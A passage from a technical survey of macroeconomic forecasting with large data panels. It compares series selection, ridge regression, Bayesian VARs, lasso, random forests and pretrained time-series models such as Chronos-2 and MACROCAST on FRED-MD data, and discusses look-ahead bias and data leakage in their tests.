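Bai and Ng regard changing selections as an advantage, because they let the forecast adapt when economic relationships change. But some of the changes must be noise, and others occur only because the sample gets longer. For one-month forecasts, the average number of series selected rose from 32 in the 1970s to 74 in the 1990s. A longer sample raises the t-statistic of an unchanged relationship, so this growth doesn't mean more series had become useful.

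Bai and Ng also conclude that more series have predictive power at long horizons. This may be partly an artefact, because overlapping twelve-month targets inflate ordinary t-statistics for slow-moving series, and Bai and Ng mention no correction when describing the test.

A forecaster who selects series also needs separate factors for each target and horizon. Interest rates led the t-statistic rankings for inflation one month ahead, but at twelve months they ranked below fiftieth, behind the real money supply, housing starts and employment. Eight targets at three horizons would need 24 sets of factors. Using separate factors makes it difficult to explain why the forecasts for output and employment have moved in different directions, because they no longer share an estimate of the business cycle.

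### Selection inside the estimation window

A fair test has to repeat the selection at every forecast date, using only data up to that date. Choosing the series once from the whole sample lets the outcomes being forecast influence the choice.

A case with no predictability at all shows how much this matters. Take 126 series that are unrelated to the target and to one another, with 240 months for estimation and another 240 for the test. The forecaster picks the ten series most correlated with the target, reverses the sign of those with negative correlations and averages them into an index. The forecasting equation then has one coefficient on that index, estimated from the first 240 months. On average, the results are about:

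| Months used to select the series | Variance explained in the estimation period | MSE ratio in the test period, against predicting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| First 240 | 19% | 1.19 |
| All 480 | 10% | 0.91 |

When ten series are selected using the whole sample, worthless series appear to reduce the MSE by 9%, even though the forecaster estimates the coefficient entirely from earlier data. The ten series were selected partly because they happened to correlate with the target in the test months, and the same chance correlations make the forecasts look better in the test. Estimating scaling slopes or first-pass slopes from the full sample would cause the same problem. Macroeconomic series are correlated with one another, so chance correlations come in clusters, and the size of the distortion varies more from one sample to the next.

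Selecting series using only the first 240 months gives a ratio of 1.19 because the index fits those months by luck and then fails to forecast the later ones. The BIC would still include the index, since its penalty for one coefficient at 240 months requires a reduction of only about 2% in the squared residuals, and the index reduces them by 19%. The penalty doesn't account for the search through 126 series that produced the index.

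Bai and Ng reselected the series every month, and the sdim replication recalculates the slopes for each of its 420 forecasts. Boivin and Ng screened series for correlated errors without using the target, so hindsight could help them less, but their smallest panel still lost most of its advantage when they used only past data.

The threshold and other settings need the same treatment. In Bai and Ng's twelve-month inflation forecasts for the 1990s, the ratio for LARS factors was 0.62, 0.68 or 0.81, depending on the elastic net setting. A forecaster in 1990 could have compared the settings on forecasts for the 1980s, without knowing which would do best in the 1990s.

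## Other methods that use the whole panel, from ridge regression to pretrained models

Ridge regression and large Bayesian VARs keep every series in the equation and penalise large coefficients, instead of selecting series. Random forests and neural networks also drop the assumption that relationships are linear, and the newest models are pretrained on data from many other fields.

### Ridge regression and factors

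Ridge regression chooses the coefficients that minimise

sum of squared residuals + penalty × sum of squared coefficients

With a penalty of zero, ridge regression is ordinary least squares. A larger penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero, which biases the forecast but reduces estimation risk. Any positive penalty gives a unique solution, even when there are more predictors than months.

To compare ridge with a factor forecast, we can write both as regressions on all the principal components of the panel. The components are uncorrelated, so least squares estimates the coefficient on each one separately. A factor forecast keeps the estimates for the leading components whole and sets the rest to zero. Ridge multiplies every estimate by

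d²/(d² + penalty)

where d² is the component's sum of squares over the sample, which equals its eigenvalue times T. This table shows the multipliers for the eigenvalues implied by McCracken and Ng's results for 134 series:

| Component | Eigenvalue | Two-factor forecast | Ridge, penalty of 5T | Ridge, penalty of 20T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.3 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
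| 3 | 8.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Average of the other 126 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The second and third components have almost the same variance, yet the two-factor forecast uses one in full and ignores the other. Ridge gives them nearly equal multipliers, so its forecast changes little if they swap places in the next vintage. With a penalty of 5T, the multipliers add up to at most 17, so the regression behaves roughly like one with 17 coefficients or fewer instead of 134.

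Like the principal components, the multipliers do not depend on the target. Even if the eighth component is the useful one, ridge keeps only part of its effect.

In 2008, Christine De Mol, Domenico Giannone and Lucrezia Reichlin compared ridge and factor forecasts of industrial production and consumer prices, using a Stock-Watson panel of US series. The two sets of forecasts were highly correlated and about equally accurate for a wide range of ridge penalties. They should be similar if a few strong factors drive the panel, since both methods then rely mostly on the same leading components.

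### Large Bayesian VARs

Ridge regression is equivalent to assuming, before looking at the data, that the coefficients come from a normal distribution centred on zero. Such an assumption is called a prior, and priors also make it possible to estimate very large VARs. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2024) fitted a Bayesian VAR with six lags to 120 FRED-MD series. Each equation had 721 coefficients, but the first estimates used only 300 months of data.

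They used a version of the Minnesota prior, which goes back to Robert Litterman's work. It centres every coefficient on zero, except that a series' own first lag can be centred on one if the series behaves like a random walk. In the equation for series i, the coefficient on lag l of series j has a prior standard deviation of

(λ/l) × (σᵢ/σⱼ)

The ratio of σᵢ to σⱼ, the typical sizes of the shocks to the two series, adjusts for their units. Dividing by l shrinks the coefficients on distant lags more, so the prior standard deviation for the sixth lag's coefficient is a sixth of that for the first. The tightness λ works like an inverse penalty. At zero the data have no influence, and at very high values the estimates approach least squares.

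In 2010, Marta Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin showed that this works for a VAR of about 130 series, provided that λ is smaller for larger panels. If λ stays fixed, the prior variance of the predictable part of the target grows with the number of series. For standardised series with one lag each and a λ of 0.1, this variance is 20 × 0.1² = 0.2 with 20 series, a fifth of the target's total variance. With 131 series it is 1.31, which is impossible because the total is 1.

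Their large VAR gave more accurate forecasts than VARs with a handful of variables, but a 20-variable version achieved most of the gain. This fits the evidence that 40 well-chosen series estimate the main factors almost as well as the full panel.

### Few predictors or many

The lasso penalises the absolute size of coefficients instead of their squares, so it drops weak predictors that ridge would keep. With uncorrelated predictors, it moves every estimate towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero. If that amount is 1, estimates of 0.5, 3 and 10 become 0, 2 and 9, whereas a ridge multiplier of one half would give 0.25, 1.5 and 5.

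The lasso and factor models suit different situations. As Chen and Wang (2026) explain in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, the lasso relies on sparsity, meaning that only a small subset of the coefficients is sizeable. A factor model instead assumes a few common movements, which can involve every series.

In 2021, Giannone, Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri tried to estimate from the data how many predictors a model should include. In their model, each coefficient is either exactly zero or a draw from a normal distribution, and they estimated the probability of each case together with the amount of shrinkage. They applied the model to six datasets from macroeconomics, microeconomics and finance. Only one, from microeconomics, clearly favoured a few predictors. In the others, many different models were plausible, often with many predictors. They called sparsity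 an illusion because some methods always select a few predictors, whether or not the data support that choice.

Bruno Fava and Hedibert Lopes replied that this finding could be misleading. They re-examined the same model and found that the apparent number of useful predictors was sensitive to the assumed distribution of the coefficients.

The shape of that distribution determines how much large coefficients shrink. Arashi (2026), in *Robust high-dimensional Bayesian regression with non-Gaussian errors under global–local shrinkage priors*, contrasts the prior behind the lasso with "horseshoe" priors, which have a taller peak at zero and heavier tails. The lasso's prior shrinks large coefficients by a constant amount, however strong the evidence for them. Horseshoe priors leave large coefficients almost unchanged and shrink small ones heavily, so a model that uses them can more easily fit the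 same data with a few predictors.

The dispute is hard to settle with macroeconomic data because so many series are near-duplicates. If ten employment series carry the same information, ten models with one series each fit about equally well, and averaging their forecasts uses all ten series. De Mol and colleagues found that lasso forecasts, too, were highly correlated with factor forecasts. Either approach can therefore forecast well, but the series the lasso selects are not necessarily the only ones that matter.

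### Random forests and neural networks

A regression tree sorts past months into groups with a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether unemployment rose by more than 0.2 points. Its forecast is the average outcome in the group that matches the current month. A random forest averages the forecasts of hundreds of trees. Each tree is grown from a random sample of months, and each of its questions can use only a random subset of the series. The effect of one series on the forecast can depend on the value of another, and the forecaster doesn't have to specify how.

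Marcelo Medeiros and three co-authors made the strongest early case for random forests in 2021. They used FRED-MD to forecast US inflation from 1990 to 2015 and found that random forests outperformed all the other methods they tried. In 2022, Philippe Goulet Coulombe and three co-authors tested separately which features of machine learning improved forecasts. Nonlinearity brought the largest gains, mainly in periods of high uncertainty, financial stress and falling house prices. They also found that standard factors were still the best way to condense the panel.

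These results did not hold during the pandemic and the inflation that followed. Andrea Naghi and co-authors replicated the inflation study in 2024 and found that random forests forecast poorly from 2020 to 2022. One likely reason is that a forest's forecast is an average of past outcomes, so it cannot fall outside the range of its training data. Even if the sample includes the 1970s, the forecast will be too low unless the trees group the current month with months from that decade.

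Bayesian additive regression trees, a related method that adds up the predictions of 250 small trees, also did badly in a broader test. Carriero and colleagues used it to forecast 120 series from 1985 to 2019. The median RMSFE ratio against an AR(1), an autoregression with one lag, was between 1.01 and 1.02 at all four horizons they report.

A neural network did better during the inflation surge. Montes-Galdón trained one on 122 FRED-MD indicators to estimate trend inflation, and re-estimated it every month from December 2020 to November 2023. Its forecasts were more accurate than a random walk's but only about as accurate as an autoregression's. In early 2021, one version predicted inflation of close to 4% over the next year. Professional forecasters expected 2.2%, and actual inflation was 7.3%. But the professionals predicted the later fall in inflation sooner than the network did.

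### Pretrained models

A pretrained time-series model has already been fitted to a huge collection of series from fields such as energy, transport, retail and web traffic, so a forecaster can supply the history of a new series and get a forecast without estimating any coefficients. Most of these models use architectures from language models but predict numbers instead of words.

Amazon's Chronos-2, which has 120 million parameters, is one of the strongest. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, describe how it works:

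1. The model rescales each series using its own history and cuts it into short blocks called patches.
2. A "time attention" layer combines information from different patches of the same series, with weights that depend on the data.
3. A "group attention" layer does the same across related series for the same period.
4. After several rounds of both, the model gives a range of quantiles for each future month. The median can serve as the forecast.

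Most public collections contain single series, so a model trained on them learns little about using one series to predict another. Ansari and colleagues therefore generated artificial panels, including some in which one series follows another with a delay.

Carriero and colleagues compared several pretrained models with a one-factor model and a Bayesian VAR in a pseudo-out-of-sample test. These are RMSFE ratios against an AR(1) for 120 series from 1985 to 2019:

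| Model | Median, 1 month | Median, 3 months | Median, 12 months | Worst series, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.999 | 1.10 |
| Bayesian VAR | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.999 | 1.16 |
| Chronos (2024) | 0.961 | 0.966 | 0.993 | 1.09 |
| Moirai (2024) | 0.999 | 0.978 | 1.001 | 1.44 |
| TimesFM (2024) | 1.014 | 0.980 | 1.001 | 1.48 |
| Bayesian VAR plus Moirai | 0.973 | 0.960 | 0.998 | 1.14 |
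| Bayesian VAR plus TimesFM | 0.980 | 0.956 | 0.999 | 1.15 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.979 | 1.10 |

The first generation performed about as well as the econometric models but was less reliable. Lag-Llama, another model from 2024, had an error more than seven times the AR(1)'s for one series. Chronos-2 was clearly better than its predecessor and had the lowest median at every horizon.

#### A hybrid forecast

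The two "plus" rows are hybrids. Carriero and colleagues first fit the Bayesian VAR, then give its past residuals to the pretrained model and add the predicted residual to the VAR's forecast. If the VAR predicts growth of 0.2% and the pretrained model predicts a residual of +0.1 percentage points, the hybrid forecast is 0.3%.

The hybrids removed most of the pretrained models' worst failures and improved on both components at one and three months. But the plain factor model had a lower median than either hybrid at one month, and the hybrids brought no gain at twelve months. Chronos-2 alone did better than both hybrids at all three horizons.

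Carriero and colleagues explain the short-run gain by saying that the errors of the VAR and the pretrained models are nearly unrelated. They calculate the correlation between the models' RMSFE ratios across the 120 series, which is 0.07 for the VAR and TimesFM at one month. This low correlation shows that the two models do well on different series, but not that their errors for the same series are unrelated from month to month, which matters more when combining forecasts.

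#### Chronos-2 against Bayesian VARs

In May 2026, Pablo Guerron-Quintana and two co-authors compared Chronos-2 with Bayesian VARs on small, medium and large sets of FRED-MD series. Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, especially in crises. Training it further on the macroeconomic data made most of its forecasts worse, probably because a few hundred months of data are too few for such a large model. Guerron-Quintana also co-wrote the Chronos-2 paper.

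### How later data leak into a test

Forecasters don't re-estimate a pretrained model at each date, so a model released in 2024 uses the same parameters to forecast 1990 and 2020. Its training data may include the outcomes being forecast, which Carriero and colleagues call temporal contamination. Three of the six first-generation models in the 2024 comparison, including Moirai, were trained on a public repository that contains a large part of FRED-MD.

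*Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a review of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models. About 94% of the datasets had appeared in the training data of at least one of the models.

Leakage can also come from revisions. Even if the training data stop before the forecast date, they may contain figures that agencies corrected years later. For example, the first estimate of annualized US GDP growth changes by more than one percentage point on average. A model trained on revised data can learn relationships that were less clear in the data forecasters had at the time.

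In the 2024 comparison, Carriero and colleagues gave the econometric models the same kind of advantage by estimating them on all the data up to 2022. Both then beat the AR(1) for most series and were much more accurate than the pretrained models. This shows how much hindsight can help, but not how much it helped the pretrained models. FRED-MD was a tiny part of the billions of observations they were trained on, and they may have retained little of it.

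Some of their successes still look suspicious. TimesFM's median ratio for housing series was 0.555 at twelve months, largely because it predicted the collapse of 2007–09. Its forecasts may reflect a pattern common to many booms, but a model whose training data included the collapse would produce the same result.

### A real-time test without leakage

Carriero and colleagues designed MACROCAST, a model with only one million parameters, to rule out both kinds of leakage. They first trained it on about ten million artificial series with trends, cycles, sudden steps, spikes and other patterns. This stage used no economic data and took about a day on a single graphics processor.

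They then adapted the model to each FRED-MD vintage. They produced 2,100 artificial panels of 400 months each, using only the data in that vintage. They simulated some panels from factor models, Bayesian VARs and autoregressions fitted to the vintage, and made others by reshuffling blocks of its months. Training on these panels takes nine minutes, so they could repeat it for every vintage.

The test, published in June 2026, covers 123 series and vintages from August 1999 to December 2024, without forecasts for the first half of 2020. These are the median RMSFE ratios against an AR(1):

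| Model | Current month | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model | 0.977 | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Bayesian VAR | 1.007 | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.984 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.003 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| MACROCAST | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

MACROCAST's typical gains over the factor model are small. Its median is less than 1% lower at one month and about 2% lower at three months. From three months on, the factor model was no better than an AR(1) for the typical series.

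MACROCAST's main advantage is consistency across series. It beat the AR(1) for 86% of the series at one month and about 75% at twelve, while the Bayesian VAR did so for 53% and only 17%. MACROCAST's ratio was above 1.10 for only about 1% of the series at one month.

The medians also hide large differences between targets. These are the one-month ratios for the five series that Carriero and colleagues examine individually:

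| Target | Factor model | Bayesian VAR | Moirai 2.0 | Chronos-2 | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-farm payrolls | 0.873 | 0.855 | 0.807 | 0.849 | 0.747 |
| Industrial production | 0.967 | 0.962 | 0.999 | 1.011 | 0.987 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.938 | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.811 | 0.958 |
| Federal funds rate | 1.576 | 1.557 | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.863 |
| Capacity utilisation | 1.003 | 0.973 | 0.995 | 1.007 | 0.984 |

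For payrolls, MACROCAST's typical error was about 14% smaller than the factor model's, and at twelve months it was still 10% smaller than the AR(1)'s. But the factor model was more accurate than MACROCAST for industrial production and unemployment at one month, and the Bayesian VAR was the most accurate for industrial production and capacity utilisation.

The factor model forecasts the federal funds rate very poorly. Its ratio of 1.576 means that its mean squared error was about 2.5 times the AR(1)'s. Carriero and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fitting very persistent series, and point out that their VAR uses the rate in differences. The expanding estimation window probably contributed too, because it includes the early 1980s, when the rate could move by several points in a month, whereas the rate hardly moved for much of the test period. The equation may also have had too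 many factors, since Carriero and colleagues let a criterion choose up to eight, while McCracken and Ng used one or two.

MACROCAST's own advantage for this rate came mostly from the cuts of 2008–09. It did much worse than the AR(1) when the Federal Reserve raised rates steadily in 2022 and 2023. For housing, Chronos-2 was far ahead, with a median of 0.762 at twelve months, compared with 0.921 for MACROCAST and 1.023 for the factor model. Leakage could explain part of that lead, since Chronos-2's training data were not restricted by date.

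Even this test involves some hindsight, partly through the fixed transformation codes. Carriero and colleagues acknowledge that the list of 14 excluded series also relies on later information. Other researchers designed the patterns in the artificial series recently, when they could look back on decades of recessions and crises.

### A test on months after the training data

Another way to avoid temporal contamination is to wait for new data and test the model on that. Google released TimesFM-3, a model with 330 million parameters, on 31 August 2026. Ebrahim and colleagues tested it on FRED-MD for January 2025 to June 2026, after the latest documented date in its training data. Each method forecast all 18 months at once from the 240 months to December 2024, using raw levels.

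They measured accuracy by the mean absolute error, divided by the average error of a naive forecast in the estimation period:

| Method | Average over 101 series |
|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.540 |
| TiRex, another pretrained model | 0.556 |
| Average of three classical methods | 0.556 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.607 |

Automatic ARIMA fits a small model to each series' own past and uses statistical tests and criteria to choose the number of lags and differences. TimesFM-3 was statistically indistinguishable from it and from the other classical methods. A few series worsened TimesFM-3's average because it extended recent movements too far, such as the cuts in short-term interest rates in 2024.

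The test covers only one forecast per series, made at a single date, so testing on a different year and a half could easily change the ranking. Ebrahim and colleagues also used only series with no gaps, which excludes the consumer price index and the unemployment rate because both lack a value for October 2025. They did not test a factor model.

### Which models use the other series

A model that can accept a whole panel does not necessarily receive one in a test:

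| Model | Use of the other series |
|---|---|
| AR, automatic ARIMA, the 2024 versions of Chronos and TimesFM | None |
| Factor model | Through the estimated factors |
| Ridge regression, Bayesian VAR, random forest | Directly, as predictors |
| Moirai (2024) | Supplied together in the 2024 comparison |
| Chronos-2 | Possible, but the MACROCAST study does not state whether it supplied them |
| MACROCAST | Trained on panels of 32 to 126 series, but with no test of how much they help |
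| TimesFM-3 | Possible, but tested on one series at a time |

Evidence from other data suggests that related series help. Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 with and without group attention on 100 forecasting tasks from many fields. Group attention raised the average improvement over a simple seasonal forecast by 4.1 percentage points. *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that giving Chronos-2 several series together improved its forecasts of share prices and, especially, US Treasury rates.

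The case is less clear for FRED-MD. In the 2024 comparison, the original Chronos used only each series' own past. Even so, its median at one month was 0.961, against 0.965 for the factor model and 0.999 for Moirai, which was also given the other series. Part of the factor model's gain over a one-lag benchmark may therefore come from extra lags of the target rather than from the panel, as in the test of scaled principal components.
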